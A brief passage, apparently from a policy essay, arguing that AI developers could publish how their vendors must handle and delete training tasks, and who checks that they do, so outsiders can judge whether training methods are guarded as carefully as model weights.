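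Developers may well have stricter vendor rules that they don't publish. They could disclose whether vendors may keep copies of tasks, how soon vendors must delete them, and who checks that they do, without revealing the technical details. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a developer protects its training methods as carefully as its weights.
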